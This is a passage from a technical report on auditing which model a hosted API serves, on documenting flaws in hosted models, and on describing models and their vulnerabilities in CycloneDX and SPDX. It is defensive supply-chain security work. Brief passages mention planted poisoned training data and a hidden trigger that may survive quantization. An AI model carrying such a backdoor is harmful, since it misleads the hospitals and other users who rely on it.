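In most of their simulations, Gao and colleagues used samples of 250 answers, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts, with each answer up to 50 tokens long. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It did much worse when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. When text was compared character by character, the test detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three-quarters of some swaps within Meta's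 Llama family.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that matched neither the full-precision weights nor the 16-bit version. Some of these endpoints' answers differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed audit doesn't show the cause, which could be quantization, a different sampling method or a bug.

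### How many queries it takes

The cost of such a test depends mainly on the size of the change. Take a prompt to which base-latest answers only "Yes" or "No". Let p be the share of "Yes" answers before a change and q the share afterwards. A standard approximation for the number of queries needed on each side is:

```
n ≈ 7.849 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²
```

The factor 7.849 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real change. If p is 50%, the formula gives:

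| Share of "Yes" after the change | Queries before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17 |
| 70% | 91 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,562 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, so faults that affect only some requests are very hard to find. Suppose a faulty server always answers "Yes" and receives 16% of the traffic, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted in the worst hour. The overall share of "Yes" answers rises from 50% to 58%, and a tester needs about 606 queries on each side. If the faulty server receives 0.8% of the traffic, as in early August, the share rises only to 50.4%, and the tester needs about 245,000 queries on each side.

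A dishonest provider can exploit the same arithmetic by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a small share of substituted answers as both the hard case and the economically relevant one, because the provider saves money while most answers stay genuine.

### Cheaper ways to watch for changes

Repeating a test every hour requires a cheaper method. One option is to use the model's token probabilities, which some services return with the text. These show how likely the model was to pick other tokens, whereas a single answer shows only the token it picked.

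Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because the servers group requests differently and run them on different hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several queries. Its score is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages across tokens. To test whether the score is unusually high, the method compares it with scores computed after randomly shuffling the old and new samples.

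They compared the token-probability method with Gao and colleagues' test on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. They measured the chance that each method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The token-probability method scored 0.915 and the earlier test 0.670. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with token probabilities and $146 with the earlier test. Changes made with small adapters were hard to detect with any of the methods.

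In 2025 the researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. When they contacted some of the providers, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, so it isn't known what changed. All but three of the changes affected models with open weights, whose users might expect the model name to refer to the published weights.

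The researchers detected no change on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that pinned models can stay stable. However, they counted only large, abrupt shifts to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes.

Providers can make this kind of monitoring impossible, intentionally or not, by not returning token probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them.

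*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the text a model returns. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. The temperature, which controls how random the choice is, is set to zero, so the model should always pick the most likely token. On these prompts the pick still varies, because tiny numerical differences decide it. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

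Suppose base-latest answers such a prompt with "Yes" and "No" equally often, and a tester has 50 reference answers containing both. The tester later sends n queries and raises an alarm if only one of the two words comes back. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance with a probability of 2 × (½)ⁿ:

| Later queries | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.006% |

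If the tie has broken, every later answer is the same, so the tester is certain to notice. Eight queries are too few for a tester who repeats them every hour, because they would produce about 68 false alarms a year. Using 15 queries would reduce that to about one every two years.

Chauvin and colleagues instead used five prompts with three queries each and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found undecided prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. A customer whose inventory still listed the old name would have searched vulnerability records for the wrong model.

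This method also has limits. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so testers can't set it to zero. Some services hide the first tokens a model produces while reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to use the reasoning summaries that these services show users instead.

### Why an alarm doesn't identify the model

Providers can legitimately serve the same model with different default temperatures, system prompts and software. *API-TAIL* warns that an audit based on a single reference setup will mistake these differences for substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how often one test makes this mistake. The test flagged 78% of real changes of base model and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort had changed, a setting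 that controls how long the model reasons before answering.

If the weights are public, a tester can compare the service with a copy run locally. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks whether the service's answer ranks among them as chance would predict. Testers can't make this comparison with a closed model. It also won't catch a provider that recognises test queries and uses the right model only for those, which is one of the evasions described in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

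For a vulnerability record, the more important limitation is that a changed model may still have the flaw. If a certain prompt makes base-latest leak data, the direct test is to send that prompt again. General monitoring helps show when to retest and narrow down when the flaw began. The choice of test should also depend on the flaw. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, applies the MMD test to an agent's choice of tools, which may be more relevant to its security than the wording of its answers.

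### What a record can state

A record of a hosted flaw should let customers compare it with their own logs. Suppose a researcher tests base-latest regularly and finds that a certain prompt makes it reveal text from other customers' conversations. The record could contain:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Provider | ExampleLab |
| Endpoint | ExampleLab's own chat service, not a cloud reseller's |
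| Model string | `base-latest`, exactly as sent |
| Model behind the name | Unknown |
| Region | Europe; others not tested |
| Settings | Default temperature, no tools, no added system prompt |
| Last test without the flaw | 2 March, 14:00 UTC |
| First and last observations of the flaw | 3 March, 09:00 UTC, and 19 March, 16:00 UTC |
| First test without the flaw afterwards | 21 March, 10:00 UTC |
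| Evidence of the fix | ExampleLab's statement, and 60 repeat attempts without a leak |

The four times matter because the observed dates may not be the dates on which the flaw began and ended. Here the service was affected from 3 to 19 March, assuming that nobody fixed and reintroduced the flaw in between. Its status is unknown for the gaps just before and after. If the researcher had not tested the service before 3 March, its status on every earlier date would be unknown. Only ExampleLab can supply the exact times, from its deployment logs.

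The number of repeat attempts matters when the flaw is intermittent. If the prompt originally worked in 5% of attempts, 20 failures in a row would happen 36% of the time even without a fix. The chance of this drops below 5% only with 59 failures in a row. A statement from the provider is stronger evidence if it explains what changed, since a new filter may block the published prompt without fixing the underlying fault.

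Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat these tests. OpenAI told customers that it would shut down several GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026. In a forum post, *Clarification needed*, one customer asks whether the undated name `gpt-5-mini` will stop working too. A record should include the test prompts and the model's answers, because later readers may have no other evidence.

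*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws. The fields that identify the system include its version, the time the flaw appeared, a session identifier and any other software involved. The session identifier is especially useful for a hosted model because the reporter may not know which server or configuration produced an answer, but the provider can use the identifier to find out if it has kept the logs. Reporters should also give the endpoint, region and settings, because two customers who use the same version name can reach different servers.

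### Whether a hosted flaw needs a record

One view is that most hosted flaws don't need a public record, because customers can't install an update and everyone has the fix once the provider repairs its servers. The CVE Program's hosted-service tag reflects part of this reasoning. Also, if a typical endpoint changes almost once a year, as the 2025 monitoring suggests, recording every change would make the few records that matter hard to find.

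The argument works for flaws that have no further effects once they are fixed. If base-latest refused harmless requests for an afternoon, a notice on ExampleLab's status page would be enough.

The effects of a flaw in a hosted model can last after the provider fixes it. A hospital that used base-latest in March needs to know whether its patients' data leaked, even if ExampleLab fixed the service months ago. A software company may have kept code that a faulty server generated. Neither can work out whether it was affected from the service's current behaviour, and testing the service now could falsely reassure them. They need the affected dates, endpoint and region to compare with their own logs.

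A provider's fix also does not always reach everyone at once. Anthropic's routing fix reached its own customers before it reached customers on Bedrock, and a customer who stays on an old snapshot may never get a fix to the weights.

A sensible rule would be to publish a record when a security flaw may have exposed data or left harmful output behind, and to report temporary faults only on the status page. The record will help only customers who logged the time, endpoint and model name of each request. A customer who logged only "base-latest" will know that they might have been affected, but not whether they used the service while it had the flaw.

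## Describing a model in CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0

A bill of materials lets users record which model they run before anyone reports a flaw in it. Each entry can hold several identifiers, such as a package URL (purl) and a content hash. It can also hold facts that no identifier expresses, including the model's parent, training data and known vulnerabilities. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats.

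NotesBot-7B-4bit, the hobbyist's quantized copy of the medical software firm's fine-tune, is a hard example because it is two steps away from Base-7B. If Base-7B's tokenizer has a flaw, and both the firm and the hobbyist kept that tokenizer unchanged, then the quantized copy has the flaw too, even though its name, purl and weights all differ from Base-7B's.

### How the formats came to cover models

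CycloneDX began in 2017 in the community around OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. According to its own timeline, CycloneDX added support for describing vulnerabilities in version 1.4 (January 2022) and AI models in version 1.5 (June 2023). Version 1.7 was released in October 2025 and two months later became the second edition of the standard ECMA-424, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

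SPDX (System Package Data Exchange, formerly Software Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project. Version 3.0 covers AI models and datasets as well as software. SPDX (2024) specifies version 3.0.1, and a draft international standard from ISO/IEC (2026) is based on version 3.0.

The AI-specific fields in both formats came from efforts to document models for customers and regulators. CycloneDX adapted its fields from Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit and a project called VerifyML, according to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for CycloneDX files. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, performance and limits.

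The people who developed the SPDX fields wanted to go further than model cards and datasheets (the equivalent for datasets). In September 2023, Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur and King Gao gave a talk on why these were not enough. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), a paper cited by the SPDX AI Working Group, describes how more than 90 contributors developed the specification. They checked it against regulations such as the EU's AI Act, six industry use cases, interviews with practitioners and an industrial case study.

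This history helps explain why the AI-specific fields cover matters such as fairness, energy use and known limitations but do little to identify a model. Both formats instead identify models through their general software fields for version, purl and hash.

### The quantized copy in CycloneDX

A CycloneDX file consists mainly of lists, including `components`, `services`, `dependencies` and `vulnerabilities`. A model goes into `components` with the type `machine-learning-model`. The hobbyist could describe NotesBot-7B-4bit like this, with invented account names and shortened hashes:

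```json
"components": [{
  "bom-ref": "notesbot-4bit",
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "NotesBot-7B-4bit",
  "version": "8c1f05ae",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/hobbyist/NotesBot-7B-4bit@8c1f05ae",
  "components": [
    {"type": "file", "name": "model.safetensors",
     "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "d7723b90"}]},
    {"type": "file", "name": "tokenizer.json",
     "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "05fa61ce"}]}
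  ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "NotesBot-7B",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/medfirm/NotesBot-7B@40be9d17",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "Base-7B",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Base-7B@27fa904c"
        }]
      }
    }],
    "notes": "Quantized from 16 to 4 bits"
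  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {"task": "text-generation"}
  }
}]
```

CycloneDX requires only a `type` and `name` for each component, so a file that identified a model only by the name "NotesBot" would be valid but of little use to a scanner. CycloneDX recommends semantic versioning but doesn't enforce it, so a version can be a commit hash. A component can hold only one purl and one CPE name, but any number of OmniBOR identifiers and SWHIDs. If a developer also uploads the model to a container registry, the purl for that copy has to go in a second component.

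CycloneDX 1.7 allows a version range instead of a single version, but only for an external component, meaning one the user's environment is expected to provide. The BOM for an application that works with whatever revision of NotesBot a hospital has installed could include such a range. A scanner could then determine which revisions the application accepts, but not which one the hospital has.

The fragment gives a hash for each file. CycloneDX also accepts hashes for the model as a whole, but it isn't obvious what those should cover when a model has several files. Listing the files inside the model avoids this problem and gives the tokenizer its own entry, which the hobbyist could label with `cdx:ai-ml:model:tokenizer`, a property CycloneDX has registered for tokenizers.

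The separate entry is useful here because the hobbyist copied the tokenizer file unchanged, so it has the same hash as the one in Base-7B. If ExampleLab publishes the hash of the faulty file, a tool can find that file in the hobbyist's inventory even if the hobbyist forgot to name the model's parents.

Only components of type `machine-learning-model` can have a `modelCard`, which covers the model's task, architecture, inputs and outputs, performance, and considerations such as technical limitations and ethical risks. The card has no dedicated field for numerical precision. The hobbyist can put "4-bit" in the name, a note or a custom property, but another publisher may choose a different place or wording, so tools can't rely on finding it.

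The `datasets` field is probably the most useful part of the card for tracing vulnerabilities, since it can point to other components in the file. The firm's card for NotesBot-7B would point to the clinical notes it used for training. If somebody discovers that an attacker planted harmful examples in those notes, a tool can follow the reference from the dataset back to the model. The hobbyist did no training and may list no dataset, so the tool must also follow the quantized copy's pedigree to reach it.

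The `pedigree` field has three lists of related components. `ancestors` lists what a model came from, and `descendants` lists what others have made from it. `variants` lists models that are clearly related to it, but in an unknown way. A researcher who notices that Harbor-7B's weights resemble those of Base-7B, but can't tell which came first, could use `variants`.

Each entry in these lists is a full component that can have its own purl, hashes and pedigree, so the fragment nests Base-7B inside NotesBot-7B. The schema would also allow the hobbyist to put both models in a single list of ancestors. A reader could then mistake the grandparent for a second parent and conclude that the quantized copy is a merge.

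Recording what the hobbyist did to the model is harder. The pedigree's fields for commits and patches suit source code, where a developer may change a few lines, but a patch for quantization would have to replace almost every weight. The free-text `notes` field is more practical, though only people can interpret it reliably.

CycloneDX's example of a model inventory doesn't precisely identify the parent model. It describes a text-to-speech model derived from version 0.9.0 of `base-phoneme-model`. The parent's entry links to two other documents but has no purl, hash or publisher. The text-to-speech model has no purl or hash either, and the version of its training data is "SNAPSHOT". Publishers who use this example as a template will produce valid files, but scanners will be able to search them for models only by name and version.

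The hobbyist could also link to the firm's own bill of materials instead of describing the parent model again. CycloneDX calls this kind of link a BOM-Link. It contains the other document's serial number and version, and can point to a single entry. Because the link includes the version, it still leads to the old version after the firm publishes a correction.

**Vulnerabilities.** The `vulnerabilities` list can be in the same file or in a separate one. Each item has an `affects` list that points to components or services and gives a status for particular versions. Suppose the hobbyist replaces the faulty tokenizer in a later revision, `f2a6730d`. With a placeholder for the CVE number, the entry could be:

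```json
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "id": "CVE-2026-0000",
  "affects": [{
    "ref": "notesbot-4bit",
    "versions": [
      {"version": "8c1f05ae", "status": "affected"},
      {"version": "f2a6730d", "status": "unaffected"}
    ]
  }]
}]
```

The possible statuses are affected, unaffected and unknown, as in a CVE record. An entry can also give a version range, but that doesn't help with commit hashes, which have no inherent order. CycloneDX has no counterpart to the `defaultStatus` field of a CVE record, so revisions that the hobbyist doesn't list have no status.

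A separate `analysis` field records the author's assessment, for example that the flaw is exploitable or still under investigation. The field applies to the whole vulnerability, not to each item in `affects`, so if the hobbyist has reached a conclusion about the quantized copy but is still testing another model, the flaw needs two entries.

An empty `vulnerabilities` list could mean that the model has no known flaws or that nobody looked for any. Authors can remove this ambiguity with the format's `compositions` field, which states whether the information is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. Ecma International notes that the standard does not define how to enforce accuracy or completeness, so readers still have to trust the author.

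### The same model in SPDX 3.0

An SPDX 3.0 document is a graph. Models, files, people and vulnerabilities are elements, and relationships connect them. This fragment describes NotesBot-7B-4bit and its descent:

```json
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:notesbot-4bit",
  "name": "NotesBot-7B-4bit",
  "suppliedBy": "urn:example:hobbyist",
  "releaseTime": "2026-05-04T12:00:00Z",
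  "software_packageVersion": "8c1f05ae",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
  "software_downloadLocation": "<repository address>",
  "software_packageUrl":
    "pkg:huggingface/hobbyist/NotesBot-7B-4bit@8c1f05ae"
},
{
  "type": "software_File",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:weights-4bit",
  "name": "model.safetensors",
  "verifiedUsing": [{
    "type": "Hash", "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "d7723b90"
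  }]
},
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "urn:example:notesbot-4bit",
  "relationshipType": "contains",
  "to": ["urn:example:weights-4bit"]
},
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "urn:example:notesbot-4bit",
  "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
  "to": ["urn:example:notesbot"]
},
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "urn:example:notesbot",
  "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
  "to": ["urn:example:base-7b"]
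}
```

To save space, the fragment omits the entries for the two parent models and the tokenizer file, the relationship identifiers, and `creationInfo`, which records who created each element and when.

**Required fields.** SPDX divides its fields into nine profiles, of which only Core is mandatory. The AI profile defines `AIPackage`, for a model or an AI application, and the Dataset profile defines `DatasetPackage`. Both build on the ordinary software package and make some of its optional fields mandatory. The table omits `spdxId` and `creationInfo`, which every element must have.

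| Field | What it holds | `AIPackage` | `DatasetPackage` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | The name | Required | Required |
| `packageVersion` | The version, as free text | Required | Optional |
| `downloadLocation` | Where to get it | Required | Required |
| `primaryPurpose` | Its main use, such as "model" | Required | Required |
| `releaseTime` | When the supplier released it | Required | Required |
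| `builtTime` | When somebody made it | Optional | Required |
| `suppliedBy` | Who distributes it | Required | Optional |
| `originatedBy` | Who created it | Optional | Required |
| `datasetType` | The kind of data, such as text or images | Not available | Required |
| `packageUrl` | The purl | Optional | Optional |
| `verifiedUsing` | Hashes | Optional | Optional |

SPDX requires much more of a model's publisher than CycloneDX does, but the two fields most useful for matching, the purl and the hash, are optional in both formats. SPDX's required version field is free text, so "latest" would be valid.

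The requirements for datasets suit public data better than private data. The firm's clinical notes have no public release date or download address, but `DatasetPackage` requires both fields. The firm could at least mark the data as confidential and state that it contains sensitive personal information. The required build date could also help with tracing. If an attacker planted harmful examples in the notes in April, a copy assembled in March should not contain them.

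The remaining fields of `AIPackage`, all optional, include hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), performance metrics, energy consumption, a safety risk rating and free text about training. As in CycloneDX, none is meant for recording numerical precision.

Even publishers who know the format well can miss a required field. The minimal `AIPackage` example on the SPDX AI Working Group's website includes the energy used for inference and an accuracy score but omits the required supplier and release time. It also has no purl or hash.

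SPDX's *AI*, the page that defines the AI profile, sets two conformance conditions, both about licences. Each model must have exactly one relationship that gives its declared licence and exactly one that gives the licence the document's author concludes it has. The author can use `NoAssertionLicense` for either, even if nobody tried to determine the licence. A document can therefore conform to the AI profile without naming a parent model, a training dataset or any files.

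**Relationships.** SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines 59 kinds of relationship. The direction matters, because each name should complete a sentence that starts with the `from` element: "NotesBot-7B-4bit is a descendant of NotesBot-7B." The following are the most relevant to a model's origins:

| Relationship | Example |
|---|---|
| `trainedOn` | NotesBot-7B was trained on the clinical notes |
| `testedOn` | NotesBot-7B was tested on a set of sample notes |
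| `descendantOf` | NotesBot-7B-4bit is a descendant of NotesBot-7B |
| `ancestorOf` | Base-7B is an ancestor of NotesBot-7B |
| `hasVariant` | Base-7B has the variant Harbor-7B |

No relationship type means "fine-tuned from", "quantized from" or "merged from". A reader who sees only `descendantOf` can't tell whether the hobbyist stored the weights at lower precision or retrained half of them, and that difference could matter a great deal when deciding whether the flaw survived.

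Authors can record the process with the Build profile, which describes how somebody turned inputs into outputs. A `Build` element for the quantization would have NotesBot-7B as its input, the hobbyist's program as its tool and NotesBot-7B-4bit as its output. The hobbyist could also record the 4-bit setting as a parameter. SPDX designed this profile for compiling software, but SPDX treats a model as a kind of software package, so using the profile for quantization or training seems reasonable.

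An SPDX document could link an application to the hobbyist's weights that come with it using either `dependsOn` or `hasDataFile`. The definition of `hasDataFile` mentions AI model files but specifies that the relationship does not imply dependency. If the document uses `hasDataFile`, a tool that follows only dependencies would miss the model.

**Vulnerabilities.** In the Security profile, a vulnerability is an element of its own, and a special kind of relationship connects it to a product. The relationship carries the verdict:

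```json
{
  "type": "security_Vulnerability",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:flaw",
  "externalIdentifier": [{
    "type": "ExternalIdentifier",
    "externalIdentifierType": "cve",
    "identifier": "CVE-2026-0000"
  }]
},
{
  "type": "security_VexAffectedVulnAssessmentRelationship",
  "from": "urn:example:flaw",
  "relationshipType": "affects",
  "to": ["urn:example:notesbot-4bit"],
  "security_assessedElement": "urn:example:tokenizer",
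  "security_actionStatement": "Switch to revision f2a6730d"
}
```

The `assessedElement` field identifies the part where the flaw was found, here the tokenizer. Someone who has replaced the tokenizer can then see that the verdict may not apply to their copy. The `modules` field of a CVE record serves a similar purpose but contains free text, whereas `assessedElement` points to an element that can have its own hash.

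SPDX has a separate class of relationship for each verdict. The nearest CycloneDX status is in the last column.

| Verdict | SPDX relationship | SPDX class begins with | CycloneDX status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the flaw | `affects` | `VexAffected` | affected |
| It doesn't have the flaw | `doesNotAffect` | `VexNotAffected` | unaffected |
| Somebody has fixed it | `fixedIn` | `VexFixed` | unaffected |
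| Nobody knows yet | `underInvestigationFor` | `VexUnderInvestigation` | unknown |

The last row is only an approximate match, because "unknown" can apply to a model that nobody plans to test, while `underInvestigationFor` means someone is working on it. For a model that nobody is testing, the closest SPDX equivalent is probably `hasAssociatedVulnerability`, which connects a product to a vulnerability without indicating whether the product is affected.

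### The formats compared on four tasks

| Task | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the exact file | A hash on a file listed inside the model | A hash on a file element connected to the model |
| Name the parent | `ancestors` in the pedigree | A `descendantOf` relationship |
| State affected status | An `affects` entry with a status for each version | A relationship for each element |
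| Describe a hosted model | An entry in `services` | No suitable element |

CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 both identify exact files well if the author supplies a hash for each one. Both formats also accept OmniBOR identifiers and SWHIDs.

Both formats can express the same family tree, but SPDX makes it easier for an outsider to add to one. Suppose the hobbyist never mentions NotesBot-7B, and a researcher later works out that it is the parent of the hobbyist's model. In SPDX, a relationship is an element with its own author and date, so the researcher can publish one that connects the two models. In CycloneDX, the pedigree is inside the model's description, so the researcher would have to publish a second description of the hobbyist's model or attach a comment to the first.

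CycloneDX records affected status more compactly than SPDX, because one entry can list many revisions of NotesBot-7B-4bit, while an SPDX package has only one version. To record that revision `f2a6730d` fixes the flaw, an SPDX author must create a second `AIPackage` for that revision and connect it to the vulnerability with `fixedIn`. A model with 30 affected revisions needs 30 packages, although a single relationship could point to all of them.

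**Describing a hosted model.** Suppose a company called HostCo runs the hobbyist's model on its own servers and sells access under the name `notes-fast`. A customer could list it in CycloneDX as a service:

```json
"services": [{
  "bom-ref": "notes-fast",
  "provider": {"name": "HostCo"},
  "name": "notes-fast",
  "endpoints": ["<address of HostCo's service>"],
  "authenticated": true
}],
"dependencies": [{
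  "ref": "notes-fast",
  "dependsOn": ["notesbot-4bit"]
}]
```

The `dependencies` entry is the valuable part because it connects the service to a model with a purl, hashes and a pedigree, but the customer can write it only if HostCo discloses which model it runs. Without that entry, the service entry identifies a provider, an alias and an address. A service has a version field but no fields for a purl, a hash or a pedigree, and it can't have a model card.

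The entry also has no start or end date, so it can't show that `notes-fast` referred to one model in March and another in June. Customers can partly compensate by keeping old copies of their bills of materials, since CycloneDX files can include a creation time and authors should raise the version number whenever they change a file. These copies would show what the customer believed about the service at different times, but HostCo may have been running something else.

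SPDX 3.0 has nothing designed for services. A customer could describe `notes-fast` as an `AIPackage`, but that requires a download location, and customers can't download the model. The address of HostCo's service would fill the field but be misleading. If HostCo discloses the model, it is better for customers to describe NotesBot-7B-4bit itself and use `availableFrom` to name HostCo as an additional supplier.

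SPDX is working on this gap. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a new Service profile for cloud systems where a list of packages is not enough. The profile covers the services on offer, subscription terms, deployment configuration, usage and security monitoring. The deployment configuration might be a good place to record which model a name refers to.

### Flaws in the software that trained a model

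TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), which signs a model's code, weights and configuration separately, came partly from dissatisfaction with these two formats. The TAIBOM paper criticises them for not linking a vulnerability in a software library to the models trained with it.

Suppose the medical firm fine-tuned NotesBot-7B with version 2.4 of TrainKit, an invented training library. A CNA later publishes a record of a flaw in that version that lets a specially written training document silently corrupt the weights. A hospital that runs the quantized copy may therefore have a damaged model, but a scanner that checks the hospital's software finds nothing because the hospital has never installed TrainKit.

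In SPDX, the firm and the hobbyist could have recorded enough to find the connection. Each of them would describe their work as a build:

```
TrainKit 2.4  <- usesTool -  fine-tuning   - hasOutput ->  NotesBot-7B
NotesBot-7B   <- hasInput -  quantization  - hasOutput ->  NotesBot-7B-4bit
```

A tool could start at the vulnerability, go to TrainKit 2.4, find every build that used it and follow the outputs to the hospital's model. CycloneDX can hold similar information in its `formulation` section, which describes the steps used to make a component. Ecma International explicitly includes model training among these steps.

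Both formats can record the connection between a model and its training library, so the criticism is too strong if it means that they can't. It is correct that neither format has a rule for what that connection implies about vulnerabilities. A record that a vulnerability affects TrainKit doesn't extend to NotesBot-7B until someone adds a separate statement about the model. The `assessedElement` field in SPDX doesn't fill this gap, because it is meant for parts contained in a product, and the finished weights don't contain the training library.

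A bill of materials may also omit this connection, since neither format requires a firm to describe the training process and the firm may have reasons not to. Ecma International notes that organisations can keep this information in a separate document with tighter access. The hospital could then have a valid bill of materials for its model and no way to find out that TrainKit was involved.

TAIBOM defines dependencies between the parts of an AI system and passes statements about the integrity of one part to the parts that depend on it. Signed attestations show where each part came from. This would at least prompt the hospital to ask whether its model is safe.

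Applying such a rule to every vulnerability would produce many false matches, though. The NeMo flaw, for example, concerned the loading of model files, so training a model with the same release of NeMo doesn't make it harmful. Most flaws in training software probably leave no trace in the weights, so the rule could flag thousands of sound models each time somebody found a bug in PyTorch. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the flaw changed the weights.

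It would be more sensible to use the connection to decide which models to examine. The existing formats are adequate for that if publishers record how they trained their models. After the examination, each model can have an ordinary affected or unaffected status.

### Newer versions of both formats

CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma International to approve it in December. The most relevant change is to statements about whether a product is affected by a vulnerability. In the current version, these statements are often vendor claims without supporting evidence. Version 2.0 allows them to include the method used to reach the conclusion, such as a scan or a demonstrated attack, along with the evidence and the author's name and level of confidence.

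Two parties will also be able to make conflicting claims in the same document. The hobbyist might claim that quantization removed a hidden trigger from NotesBot-7B-4bit, while an independent researcher reports that the trigger still works in 40 out of 50 attempts. A hospital could read both claims and compare the evidence. This should be especially useful for derivatives, because the people who make them often can't test them as thoroughly as a large developer.

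CycloneDX 2.0 also replaces a simple verdict on exploitability with an eight-point scale. The scale runs from a component being present, through an attacker being able to reach it, to known real-world attacks. Existing files will remain usable.

In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing only and warned that it might change or withdraw some features before the final release. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release as of 12 October. The candidate increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and updates the AI, Dataset and Security profiles. According to Bennet, the changes to existing profiles include more provenance information, and a second candidate is due to cover the security of AI agents. Publishers who need a stable format for their models still have to use version 3.0.1, which lacks the Service profile.

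## How bills of materials for models are produced, and how complete they are

CycloneDX and SPDX have fields for most of the facts a scanner needs. Filling them in by hand is slow, and the author has to update the bill of materials whenever the model changes, so developers have built tools that generate it. Some tools reorganize the information on a model's repository page after publication. Others record the training as it happens, so readers depend less on the publisher's account.

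### Reading the repository page

OWASP's AIBOM Generator reads repository pages on Hugging Face. The open-source tool has belonged to OWASP's project on the security of generative AI since December 2025, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). For the hobbyist's model, it would work like this:

1. Someone enters the repository name, `hobbyist/NotesBot-7B-4bit`.
2. The tool fetches the model card, the configuration, the licence and other public information about the repository.
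3. It sorts these facts into the fields of a CycloneDX 1.6 file. If the user switches on an optional setting, a language model adds further details.
4. It gives the file a completeness score out of 100 and suggests improvements.

Anyone can produce a document for almost any public model, because the publisher doesn't have to cooperate. The disadvantage is that the tool has no access to the training process, so if the hobbyist's model card names the wrong dataset, the bill of materials will too. The person who runs the tool can also override the model's name, version and manufacturer. An example in OWASP's user guide, *AIBOM Generator*, relabels Google's `bert-base-uncased` as "My Custom BERT", version 1.0.0, from Acme Corp.

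In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) tried an earlier, similar generator on 312 models and also found incomplete metadata and model cards that followed no common standard.

### Recording the training

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a prototype that trains the model itself and signs a record of what it did. The developer has to hand over the training to a platform that acts as a neutral observer:

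1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). The platform doesn't accept the developer's own code.
2. A worker machine runs a fixed training program in an isolated container.
3. The worker notes the input files, the settings, the software environment and the results.
4. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each dataset, model and other file, and signs the list of hashes. The list follows in-toto, a framework for signed records of each step in making software.
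5. It writes a CycloneDX file that refers to this list, signs that as well, and stores everything.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash. The developer therefore can't swap the weights afterwards without causing a mismatch, or claim to have used a dataset other than the one uploaded. If training started from an existing model, the signed list includes that model's hash, which is better evidence of the parent model than a sentence on a model card.

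The recording takes little time. Vandendriessche and colleagues measured it on a single machine with a consumer graphics card:

| Epochs | Training time | Time to generate the bill of materials | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 2.9% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

Training for more epochs doesn't make the files larger, so this test doesn't show how long the platform would take to hash a 14-gigabyte model. Hashing would probably still take only a small fraction of the time needed to train one. The documents also took up little storage compared with the models.

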